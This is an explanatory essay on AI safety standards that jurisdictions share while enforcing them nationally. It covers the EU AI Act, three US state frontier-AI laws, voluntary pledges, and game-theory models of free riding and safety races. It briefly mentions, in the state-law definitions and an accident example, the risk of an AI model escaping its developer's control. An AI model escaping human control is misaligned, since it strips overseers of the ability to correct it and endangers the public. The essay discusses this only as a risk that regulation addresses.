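# Harmonized AI safety standards without shared enforcement

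## How AI safety rules are shared while enforcement is not

AI safety rules are requirements that a government or standards body places on companies that build or use artificial intelligence, to prevent harm. They cover matters like how a developer tests a model before release, what it publishes about the dangers it found, and how quickly it reports an accident. Since about 2023, governments have written many such rules and borrowed freely from one another. When several jurisdictions (countries, US states or other bodies that make and apply their own law) adopt a safety requirement in the same or nearly the same words, that requirement is a common standard and the jurisdictions are its members.

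A common AI safety standard does not settle who enforces it. Most members have kept enforcement national, each deciding how often to inspect, which breaches to pursue and how severely to punish them. A government can therefore adopt the standard but enforce it leniently against the companies it hosts. If leniency benefits that government, the arrangement may reward the members that do least to uphold it. A common standard might still be worth having, and members might find other ways to discipline one another, such as keeping a lax member's companies out of their markets. Judging between these possibilities requires knowing who holds each enforcement power, which for AI varies considerably from place to place.

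### The requirement, the check and the penalty

The phrase "adopting a standard" combines three things that different bodies can control. The first is the written requirement, which sets out what a company must do. The second is checking whether the company does it, through inspections, audits, tests or compulsory reports. The third is the penalty, including who decides on it.

Suppose five neighbouring towns adopt one hygiene code for restaurants that requires every kitchen to keep raw chicken below five degrees. Each town employs its own inspectors and sets its own fines. Four of the towns inspect every kitchen twice a year. The fifth, Easton, has one inspector, who works one day a week. Easton is a lax member, meaning that it keeps the common standard on its books but checks or punishes breaches less than the others do.

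Some people from the other towns eat in Easton and go home ill. The cost to their own towns is a spillover, meaning a cost or benefit that one member's conduct brings to others. A strict town also produces spillovers, but beneficial ones. Tourists visit the whole district because of its reputation for safe food, and they fill Easton's tables too, although the other four towns paid for that reputation. Easton is free riding, meaning that it enjoys a benefit that others pay to produce without paying its own share. A catering firm now moves its kitchen to Easton because of the Tuesday inspector and keeps selling in all five towns. This is regulatory arbitrage, a firm's choice of location or legal structure to face weaker rules or enforcement. Finally, the inspector finds a warm fridge one Tuesday and decides not to record it. This is forbearance, an enforcer's decision not to act on a breach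 it knows about.

An inspector can show forbearance only toward a violation he knows about. If he never opens the fridge, Easton has failed to check, and it needs more inspectors rather than sterner ones. Forbearance also doesn't always make a town lax. An inspector who gives a cook a week to replace a broken fridge may do more to keep the chicken cold than one who fines on the spot. A town may also issue few fines because its kitchens are clean, so laxity is harder to establish than it sounds.

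The towns could also share enforcement, which means that a body or procedure no single member controls decides monitoring and penalties. They could do this through a district inspectorate or a joint panel that sets the fines. They could also share one part and keep the other, for example by having district inspectors report to town magistrates. Real arrangements are often mixed in this way.

### One European text, many enforcers

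The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a regulation, so the same text binds companies in all 27 member states without each parliament having to pass its own version. It sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists nine banned practices at the top level, including social scoring and apps that make sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk uses, the next level down, include software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores people for loans or assists in robotic surgery. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks.

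The EU's AI Act is a single text, but several authorities enforce it. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the rest, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers AI used by the EU's own institutions. Broad enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with all three sharing responsibility, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

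A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had given the AI Office exclusive charge of certain finished systems as well as models. The Office now supervises systems that run on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group makes both, such as a chatbot sold by the model's developer. It also supervises AI inside the very largest online platforms and search engines. As exceptions to the first power, national authorities still supervise AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, in critical infrastructure and in the courts, as well as systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. They also supervise most companies that only use somebody else's system.

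In the terms above, the EU has shared enforcement for general-purpose models, since no single government controls the AI Office. For a recruitment tool that a start-up builds on another company's model, it has one requirement and 27 sets of enforcers. The penalties are partly national too. Under the amended Act, member states set their own rules on penalties, which may include warnings and other non-monetary measures, provided the result is "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The Act also caps fines. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the cap is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with more lenient treatment for smaller firms. These caps do little to prevent lenient penalties, so two authorities could lawfully respond to the same breach with a warning in one country and a large fine in the other.

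### Why the high-risk rules are late

National enforcement matters most for the high-risk rules, which do not apply yet. The Omnibus delayed the rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council of national governments followed on 29 June, and the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the first rules were due to apply.

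| Date | What starts to apply | Who mainly enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans | National authorities |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models (enforcement from 2 August 2026) | AI Office |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most remaining rules | National authorities and AI Office |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | National authorities and AI Office |
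| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | National authorities, apart from systems in the AI Office's charge |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Mostly national authorities |

The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities.

The first reason concerns harmonised standards, which are European technical standards whose users EU law presumes to be in compliance. A harmonised standard turns a vague legal duty to manage risk into steps that an engineer can follow and an inspector can check. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records the delays. The Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023. They missed a deadline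 of April 2025 and then a second one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management in companies that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in preparation. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It instead points companies to a voluntary code of practice, which brings no presumption of compliance.

The second reason, which bears more directly on enforcement, is that several governments were slow to set up the authorities they had agreed to create to apply the high-risk rules. Their delay became a reason to postpone companies' duties throughout the Union. Nothing suggests that any government delayed on purpose. Still, weak national institutions loosened a common requirement, and member states that had acted promptly got no benefit from doing so.

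The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

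The Omnibus presents timely guidance as a way to reduce "divergent interpretation and uneven application of the rules across Member States". But it also took away some of the Commission's tools for ensuring consistent application. For example, the Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for the plans companies use to monitor high-risk systems after sale. It will now publish a voluntary template by September 2027.

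### Three American states

The United States has no federal law of this kind, and its common standard has developed through states copying one another. California was first, with SB 53 in September 2025. New York had passed a rather different law, the RAISE Act, but then replaced its text with one close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the replacement by 27 March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July.

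All three laws apply to frontier models, defined as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They place their main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Their definitions of catastrophic risk match almost word for word. Each covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which it helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Each law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework on the same ten topics. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes them as a de facto national standard because developers of the most advanced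 models operate in all three states.

Each state has built its own system for enforcing the shared rules. This comparison draws on the California statute as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
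|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| Normal reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
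| Who sues over safety breaches | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | State Attorney General |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

At the end of 2026, only California's law is in effect. In each state, a single elected official decides whether to go to court. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois Attorney General has exclusive power to enforce that state's law, and the AGORA text of SB 53 reserves civil actions for California's Attorney General. None of the three statutes gives another state's officials a role in that decision. The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold would face a fine of at most 0.2 per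 cent of a year's revenue for a first violation.

The states differ most in how they check compliance. Illinois will require a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor access to unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the report. California and New York rely on reports from developers and the public, and California also relies on protected whistleblowers. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine point out. A smaller difference is in who controls the reporting schedule. All three states require regular summaries of the risks from models that a developer uses internally, by default every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state, while in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to it.

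Although the statutes match, their requirements vary between companies because each developer fills in most of the details. The law lists the topics a framework must cover, and the company decides what counts as a dangerous capability and what it will do if it finds one. The company is then liable for breaking its own framework, which probably makes cautious lawyers prefer modest promises. A company can presumably publish the same framework in all three states, so the states will differ mostly in how closely anyone reads it.

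The statutes allow for a common federal rule. A developer could satisfy each state's incident-reporting duty by meeting an equivalent federal standard that the state has designated. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require independent audits. Congress has passed no such standard so far.

### Standards and pledges without an enforcer

Outside the EU and the American states, common AI safety standards are mostly voluntary. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published the best-known one, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how management reviews the results. ISO does not certify organisations itself, so a company that wants a certificate pays a private auditor. The standard carries no penalty for failure beyond the loss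 of the certificate.

In October 2023 the G7 group of large democracies agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire and the OECD publishes their answers, so outsiders can compare one company's account with another's. But companies report on themselves, participation is voluntary, and a poor answer carries no fine.

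Pledges made at the international AI summits are even weaker. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back models whose risks they could not keep within limits. No government or court can enforce the promise itself. Governments' own summit declarations are not binding either, and not every government signs them. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to endorse the closing statement at Paris in February 2025.

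State law can make voluntary standards indirectly enforceable. Under the three state laws, a developer's required framework must describe how the developer takes account of international standards. If a company states in its framework that it follows ISO/IEC 42001 and then does not, an attorney general could in principle sue it for violating that framework. The decision to sue would still be up to one state, and the international body would have no part in it.

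### A precedent in budget policy

These arrangements are too new to have much of a record, but the EU has run a comparable one in another field since the late 1990s. Under the Stability and Growth Pact, member states agree to keep their yearly deficits within 3 per cent of national output and their public debt within 60 per cent, or at least falling towards that level. Each country still writes its own budget. The Commission monitors the figures and recommends how to respond to a breach, but the governments' own finance ministers, meeting in the Council, decide on the penalties. In more than two decades, they have not fined any country for an excessive deficit. The parallel with AI is imperfect because governments themselves break the Pact's rules, whereas a lax enforcer of AI rules overlooks breaches by companies.

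## The case that unenforced common standards reward lax members

One view is that common AI standards without shared enforcement reward governments that sign and then ignore violations. People who hold this view usually object to agreeing on the text first and leaving enforcement for later, rather than to common standards themselves. When AI executives proposed an international standards body to the G7 leaders in June 2026, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, urged the leaders to accept, but only if the result was enforceable. Otherwise, it warned, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

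The Brookings argument is mostly about companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, extends the worry to governments. Each country benefits when others restrict dangerous AI but would rather keep its own developers' advantages, and a government can sign a safety agreement while secretly continuing the development it restricts.

A lax member could benefit from other members' safety work without doing its share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by an international group of scientists, notes that AI "does not respect borders". If nine countries check models carefully before release, people in the tenth are safer too.

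A lax member gets the trust that comes with signing common standards. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University argues that countries should recognise one another's safety certificates when they are based on a common technical framework. That would spare companies a lot of duplicate testing, but a certificate from a lax member would then be accepted wherever one from a strict member is.

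Finally, lighter checks can attract companies. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe in *AI regulation* how companies that move to a low-regulation country share their gains with it through jobs and exports, which encourages its government to loosen regulation further. Their example is Ireland, whose low taxes and light regulation attracted technology companies while other EU countries bore some of the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then tried to match it. Lancieri and colleagues mainly discuss countries whose rules differ. Under a common standard the rules are the same, so a government that still wants to compete for companies has to do so through lighter enforcement. The argument so far concerns only this incentive, not whether AI companies actually move because of it.

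### Ten members, one of them lax

In a hypothetical example, ten equal members adopt the same AI safety standard. Enforcing it strictly costs a member 6 in inspectors, court cases and slower product launches. That member's enforcement gives every member, including itself, a benefit of 1 in safety and trust.

If all ten members are strict, each receives 10 in benefits, pays 6 and nets 4. If one turns lax, it still receives 9 from the others and pays nothing, so it nets 9. If its light checks also attract business worth 1, it nets 10.

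| | Each strict member nets | Each lax member nets |
|---|---|---|
| All ten strict | 4 | – |
| Nine strict, one lax | 3 | 9 (10 with attracted business) |
| One strict, nine lax | −5 | 1 |
| All ten lax | – | 0 |

A member that turns lax saves 6 and loses only the 1 that it was providing to itself, so it gains 5 however many of the others are strict. The other nine lose 1 each, which leaves the group 4 worse off. But every member has the same incentive, and if they all turn lax, each ends up with 0 instead of 4.

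Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each participant does better by defecting whatever the others do, but when all defect, all do worse than if they had cooperated. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes rivalry between states in the same way. In its model, each state wants more AI capability than its rival and falls behind if it slows down for safety while the rival keeps going, so both cut safety to the lowest workable level.

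A shared enforcer could change the sums by penalising laxity. Let p be the probability that a lax member pays a penalty and F the size of that penalty. Laxity then brings 9 − pF on average, while strictness brings 4, so laxity stops paying once

pF ≥ 5.

Counting the attracted business, the threshold is 6. A certain penalty need only be 5. If the chance of being penalized is one in ten, the penalty has to be 50, and if it is one in a hundred, 500. If the chance is zero, so is the expected penalty, and no fine is large enough to deter anyone.

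The probability p is the chance that monitors detect laxity multiplied by the chance that the enforcer then acts. If monitors detect half of all lax members and the enforcer acts on a fifth of those cases, p is only 0.1. Even good monitoring can therefore deter little if the enforcer rarely acts, as may have happened under the Stability and Growth Pact.

More generally, a member gains nothing from laxity when the expected penalty, pF, is at least c − b + g, where c is the cost of strict enforcement to the member, b is the benefit it keeps at home and g is the business that laxity would attract. The result depends heavily on b. When a recruitment tool unfairly rejects applicants, most of the victims live where employers use the tool. A government that protects its own job-seekers might gain a benefit of 7 from enforcement that costs 6, and would then enforce strictly without the threat of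 a penalty. The free-riding argument is much stronger for harms that cross borders, and for systems that one member checks and the others import.

### When safety depends on the weakest member

In the example, each member's effort adds to a total. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city's defences to illustrate this arrangement and two others. Safety is an additive good if it depends on the total work everyone puts into the wall. It is a weakest-link good if attackers climb over the lowest stretch, because then only the least diligent builder's section matters. It is a best-shot good if the city has several walls and only the highest one counts.

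Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that when people act separately, free riding causes a smaller shortfall from the ideal amount for weakest-link goods than for additive goods, and a larger one for best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in the laboratory.

The example becomes a weakest-link case if every member receives 10 when all ten are strict and nothing when even one is lax. If all are strict, each still nets 4. A member that turns lax saves 6 but loses the benefit of 10, so it ends up with 0, or 1 if it attracts business, instead of 4. No member has a reason to be lax as long as the others are strict.

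A strict member with even one lax partner loses 6 and gains nothing. A government that expects any partner to be lax should therefore be lax itself, and a world in which all ten are lax is also stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. In the example, strictness is worth the risk only if a government thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that all nine others are strict (because 0.6 × 10 = 6). If it treats their choices as independent and equally likely to be strict, it must be about 94.5 per cent sure of each one, compared with 60 per cent if it had only one partner.

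Experiments suggest that groups often fail this test of trust. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* collects results from games in which each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and was paid according to that choice and the lowest choice in the group. In Weber's version, everyone earned 90 cents if all chose 7, but a player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 lost 30 cents. By the fifth round, 86 per cent of pairs had settled on the best outcome, but 80 per cent of groups of six and every group of eight or more had fallen to the lowest effort. Players in those groups chose low effort because they were unsure of one another, not because they could gain by shirking while the rest worked hard.

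Weber also found that starting with two players and gradually adding newcomers, up to twelve, partly solved the problem. When newcomers had seen the results of earlier rounds, several groups kept their effort high, and some stayed at the maximum. When newcomers hadn't seen them, every group fell to the lowest effort level. A standard that starts with two or three governments and adds others who can see the members' record of compliance might therefore hold up better than one that starts with ten.

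The remedy depends on everyone wanting the best outcome, and unequal members may not. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) finds that identical members need no coordinated policy in a weakest-link case, whereas unequal ones do, and that coordination among unequal members fails without side payments. Suppose strictness costs one of the ten members 12 instead of 6. That member would lose 2 by being strict even if everyone else were perfectly reliable, so it will be lax and everyone will end up with nothing. The other nine could fix this by together paying it slightly more than 2, and would still be far better off. A fine could force the same result, but the payment is probably easier to agree on.

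Scholars have not settled which game describes AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models behave in strategic situations, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas. It treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, a problem of assurance in which each side would cooperate if it could count on the others. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) likewise allows that AI governance may be a problem of assurance. Which game applies probably depends on the harm.

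Deliberate misuse comes closest to the weakest-link case, because the attacker can choose which model to use. Someone who wants help making a pathogen will look for the most permissive capable model, wherever its developer is based. As Grey and Segerie point out, one company's strong security offers limited protection if bad actors can exploit a competitor's weaker system. Ten strict members may also achieve very little if a country outside the agreement hosts an equally capable model without safeguards.

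Accidents do not belong in the weakest-link category, even when a single one could be catastrophic, as with an AI that escapes human control, because nobody steers them toward the laxest country. If each lax member independently adds a 1 per cent chance of disaster, one lax member creates a risk of 1 per cent and ten create a risk of about 9.6 per cent. Since the total risk rises almost in proportion to the number of lax members, each member can leave most of the safety work to the others, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. The same applies to harms that build up gradually, such as a flood of AI-generated falsehoods.

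Safety research is closer to a best-shot good. Once one country has found a reliable way to test models, the others can copy it, so each has a reason to wait. Sharing such research need not put a country at much of a disadvantage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that some safety advances give little competitive edge, and compares them to the safety information that the rival aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus share.

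### Why a race makes laxity more tempting

A government may also be lenient with its developers because it fears losing a technological race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how such a race affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

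A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e to it, where s is the safety level and e is the enmity between teams. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if this exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety.

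Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

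Surprisingly, knowing how capable rivals are makes things worse in the model, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. This result doesn't count against monitoring by a shared enforcer, which would mostly report how careful teams are. The model has no inspectors or penalties through which such reports could matter.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reaches a more conditional result. In its model, developers advance in rounds toward a large prize. Safe developers move at speed 1, and their precautions reduce their payoff each round. Unsafe developers avoid this loss and move faster, at speed v, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing better, and the model tracks which behaviour spreads.

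When the prize is close, the outcome depends on two thresholds for the risk of a setback. If all developers are unsafe, they arrive v times as fast but keep their winnings only if they avoid a setback, so safety is better for the group when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe developer who races a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe behaviour spreads only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3v). At v = 1.5, the thresholds are about 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, developers choose safety without any rules. Between the two, the group would be better off safe but unsafe behaviour spreads, so regulation helps. Below 33 per cent, unsafe development is better for the group too, and rules that forbid it do harm. If the prize is a long way off, safe behaviour tends to spread without regulation, and sometimes there is too much of it.

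Welfare in this model is the average payoff of the racers. An AI accident would also hurt people outside the race, so the range in which regulation is harmful is probably smaller than in the model. Han and his co-authors used a model because data on the race were lacking, and nobody knows which range real AI development falls into.

In a sequel, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), safe developers could slow down unsafe ones by giving up some of their own speed. This punishment could restore safety in the middle range, but it could also suppress useful risk-taking where the danger was low. Rewarding safe developers avoided that problem.

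The players in these models are developers, not governments. A lax member matters because it leaves its developers free to take the fast option, while strict members' developers cannot. The models therefore support the claim that laxity can be tempting, but only under certain conditions, and they can't show how often governments give in to that temptation.

### Joining an agreement and following it

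A long list of signatories is weak evidence that a standard works, because developers can join an agreement without following it. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model joining and following as separate decisions in a development race. Before each race, two players can promise each other to be safe, and the promise binds only if both make it. Some unsafe players, whom they call honest, never promise anything. Others promise and then cut corners to exploit partners who will be safe only under an agreement. Only players who break a promise face punishment, either from their partner or from an outside institution.

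This arrangement raised safety in the middle range more than punishment alone did, and it left alone players who openly took risks where the danger was low. It also revealed a subtler free rider, who keeps every promise but leaves the burden of punishing to others. Governments that judge one another face the same temptation.

In the ten-member example, suppose that trust makes up 2 of the lax member's 9 and that only signatories enjoy it. With nine strict members in place, a tenth country nets 9 if it signs and is lax, 7 if it stays out and 4 if it signs and is strict. If a perfect enforcer has power over signatories only, the country can no longer gain by signing and being lax, but it does best by staying out and getting 7, so it still free rides from outside the agreement. A large fine doesn't help if the country can leave without paying it. By leaving, the country loses only the 2 in trust,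 unless the others also close their markets to it.

The original members could declare that the agreement lapses unless all ten join. The tenth would then get 0 by refusing and 4 by joining. But the threat isn't fully believable, because nine strict members would still net 3 each without the tenth and might well go ahead. The economist Scott Barrett argued similarly that environmental treaties work when their terms give countries reasons both to take part and to comply.

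In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks the same question about an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI development. Either country can decline to join, or join and then continue development in secret. Cooperation can hold if monitoring thorough enough to discourage cheating costs each country no more than the agreement is worth to it. For the ten members, that limit is 4 each, so an inspectorate that costs each of them 5 would leave them worse off than no agreement.

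In Gan's main scenario, the pause agreement can last until about month 19. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a member that cheats needs less and less time to get ahead, and the others have less time to respond. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to about month 32. These figures come from assumed payoffs for an outright pause, which is a far more demanding commitment than a safety standard. But they show that a government's decision to join can depend on how well enforcement works, and that this decision can change over time.

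### Why the enforcer should come first

Holders of this view conclude that governments should set up a shared enforcer before or alongside the common text. In the example, all ten members net 0 before anyone signs and would net 4 under an enforced agreement, so all have something to gain from accepting the enforcer. Suppose instead that they first sign an unenforced text and nine of them apply it strictly. The lax member now nets 9 and would drop to 4 under an enforcer, so it will block the creation of one if unanimity is required.

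Monitoring can help even without large fines. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that agreements with verification are likely to be more stable because the other side can respond as soon as it detects a breach, leaving the cheat with only a small lead. In the example, quick detection reduces the gain from laxity below 5, so a smaller penalty is enough to deter it.

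The precedents do not all fit this conclusion neatly. Brookings cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering and which can blacklist countries that fall short. It also cites the Basel rules on how much capital banks must hold, but each country's own regulators enforce those common rules, which is the kind of arrangement said to reward lax members.

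The main objection is that governments may refuse any agreement on these terms. UNU's Marwala thinks a single global AI regulator is unlikely because AI matters too much to states for them to give up sovereignty over it. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that even broad harmonisation will happen unless governments come to see AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. Governments may also object to inspection itself. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security.

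A government that values its control over enforcement at more than 4 would turn down the enforced agreement, and if all ten felt that way, they would stay at 0. Whether an unenforced text would do better depends on how many members would be strict without compulsion. If six were strict, those six would only break even. If seven were, each would net 1, while each of the three lax members would net 7. No member in the example would volunteer to be strict, since each gains 5 by turning lax, but real governments might if their own countries kept enough of the benefit of enforcement.

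## The case that common standards help even without common enforcement

The ten-member example assumes that governments decide whether to be lax by weighing their gains and losses. Many treaty scholars doubt that governments usually behave this way. They think most governments intend to keep the agreements they sign, and fall short because the wording is unclear or they lack the people to carry it out. If so, a common AI standard can improve conduct without any shared penalty, and governments that want it to work better should clarify it and help weaker members before designing fines.

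### Unclear rules and missing inspectors

Two legal scholars, Chayes and Chayes (1993), give the best-known statement of this view in *On Compliance*. They admit that nobody can prove either that states generally keep their promises or that states break them whenever doing so benefits them. They assume the first because they find it more useful and have some reasons to think it plausible. A ministry that kept recalculating the value of every treaty would get little else done, so officials normally follow existing rules. Governments also spend years negotiating a text, which gives them time to remove whatever they could never accept.

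Breaches then need another explanation. Some are really disputes about vague language, some occur because large changes take time, and others come from a lack of capacity. Any government, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But to comply with a treaty on sulphur emissions, a government has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes laws, technical knowledge and inspectors. AI safety standards are like the sulphur treaty because governments must use them to change how companies behave.

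Chayes and Chayes cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't compile the figures without technical help, so fining them would not have produced the data.

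Some of the problems with the EU's AI Act look similar. In February 2026 the Commission missed a legal deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. The same month, Christoph (2026) pointed out in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* that the criteria for a "serious incident", which developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report, were still partly unspecified. Qualified evaluators were also scarce. With these gaps, even an enforcer that could impose enormous fines would have struggled to know whom to fine.

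Better-equipped governments can help the others. Thurnherr (2025) argues that the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, should by default share their evaluation standards, incident definitions and testing software with institutes elsewhere. This would reduce duplicated work, and wider agreement on reasonable standards might leave companies fewer jurisdictions with weak rules to move to. But instructions for drawing dangerous capabilities out of a model could also help someone misuse it, so Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods. Less experienced institutes may therefore get the least help with the most dangerous capabilities.

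Governments also partly choose how much capacity they have. A rich country that gives its AI authority three employees could hire more inspectors, while a poor country might not be able to. Chayes and Chayes would hold a government accountable for failing to pass the necessary laws, but they say less about one that passes the laws and then gives the agency too little money or staff.

Chayes and Chayes also think other scholars have exaggerated the problem of free riding. Members whose own benefit from an agreement exceeds their cost will keep complying even if a few others defect, and most agreements can survive some breaches. Average speeds on American highways are perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and the police tolerate this as long as drivers don't go much faster. Chayes and Chayes accept that an agreement may collapse if too many members defect, or if a major one does so flagrantly.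 AI standards can probably tolerate the least laxity on deliberate misuse, where the most permissive member matters most.

Persuasion can sometimes correct even a deliberate breach. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although its missile-defence treaty with the United States allowed such radars only at the edge of the country. The United States objected for years without leaving the treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. However, American officials had linked progress on future arms agreements to the dispute, which also put some pressure on the Soviet Union.

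### How one strict market can change products elsewhere

A common standard may also work even if only one large member enforces it seriously. Companies that sell in many countries sometimes build to the rules of the strictest one and sell the same product everywhere. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford named this pattern after the EU's success in exporting its rules. If the effect applied to AI, a company based in a country that enforces the standard laxly would still follow it to sell in a strict one.

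Suppose an AI company expects to earn 100 in Europe before paying 30 to comply with a European rule, so it stays. Selling the compliant version elsewhere would lose it 10, because some customers there prefer the unrestricted product, but maintaining a second version would cost 20, so the company will sell the European version everywhere. If it could switch off the European restrictions by location at a cost of 1, it would keep two versions, and other countries would gain nothing. If compliance cost 120, it would leave Europe.

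Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for the effect. The jurisdiction needs a large consumer market, the capacity to regulate, and the political will to set strict rules. It must also regulate something that, unlike capital, cannot easily move away, such as sales to its consumers. Finally, companies must find it impractical or unprofitable to divide their production between markets. The reason may be legal, as with a global merger that cannot go ahead in only some countries, or technical, or simply that one version is cheaper to make.

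The EU's market is clearly large enough, with about 450 million consumers. Its capacity is less certain because evaluators are scarce, and its political will seems to have weakened. The think tank CEPA describes competitiveness as Europe's new priority, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI.

The last two conditions are harder to judge for frontier AI, because a model is easier to divide between markets in some respects than in others. Training produces a single set of weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and a second training run for Europe would be very expensive. A developer that tests those weights for dangerous abilities, or secures them against theft, protects people everywhere. But developers add many safeguards after training, including content filters, age checks and limits on particular features, and can vary these by the user's location. European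 enforcement is therefore more likely to spread practices that apply to the model itself than those that apply to the service built on it.

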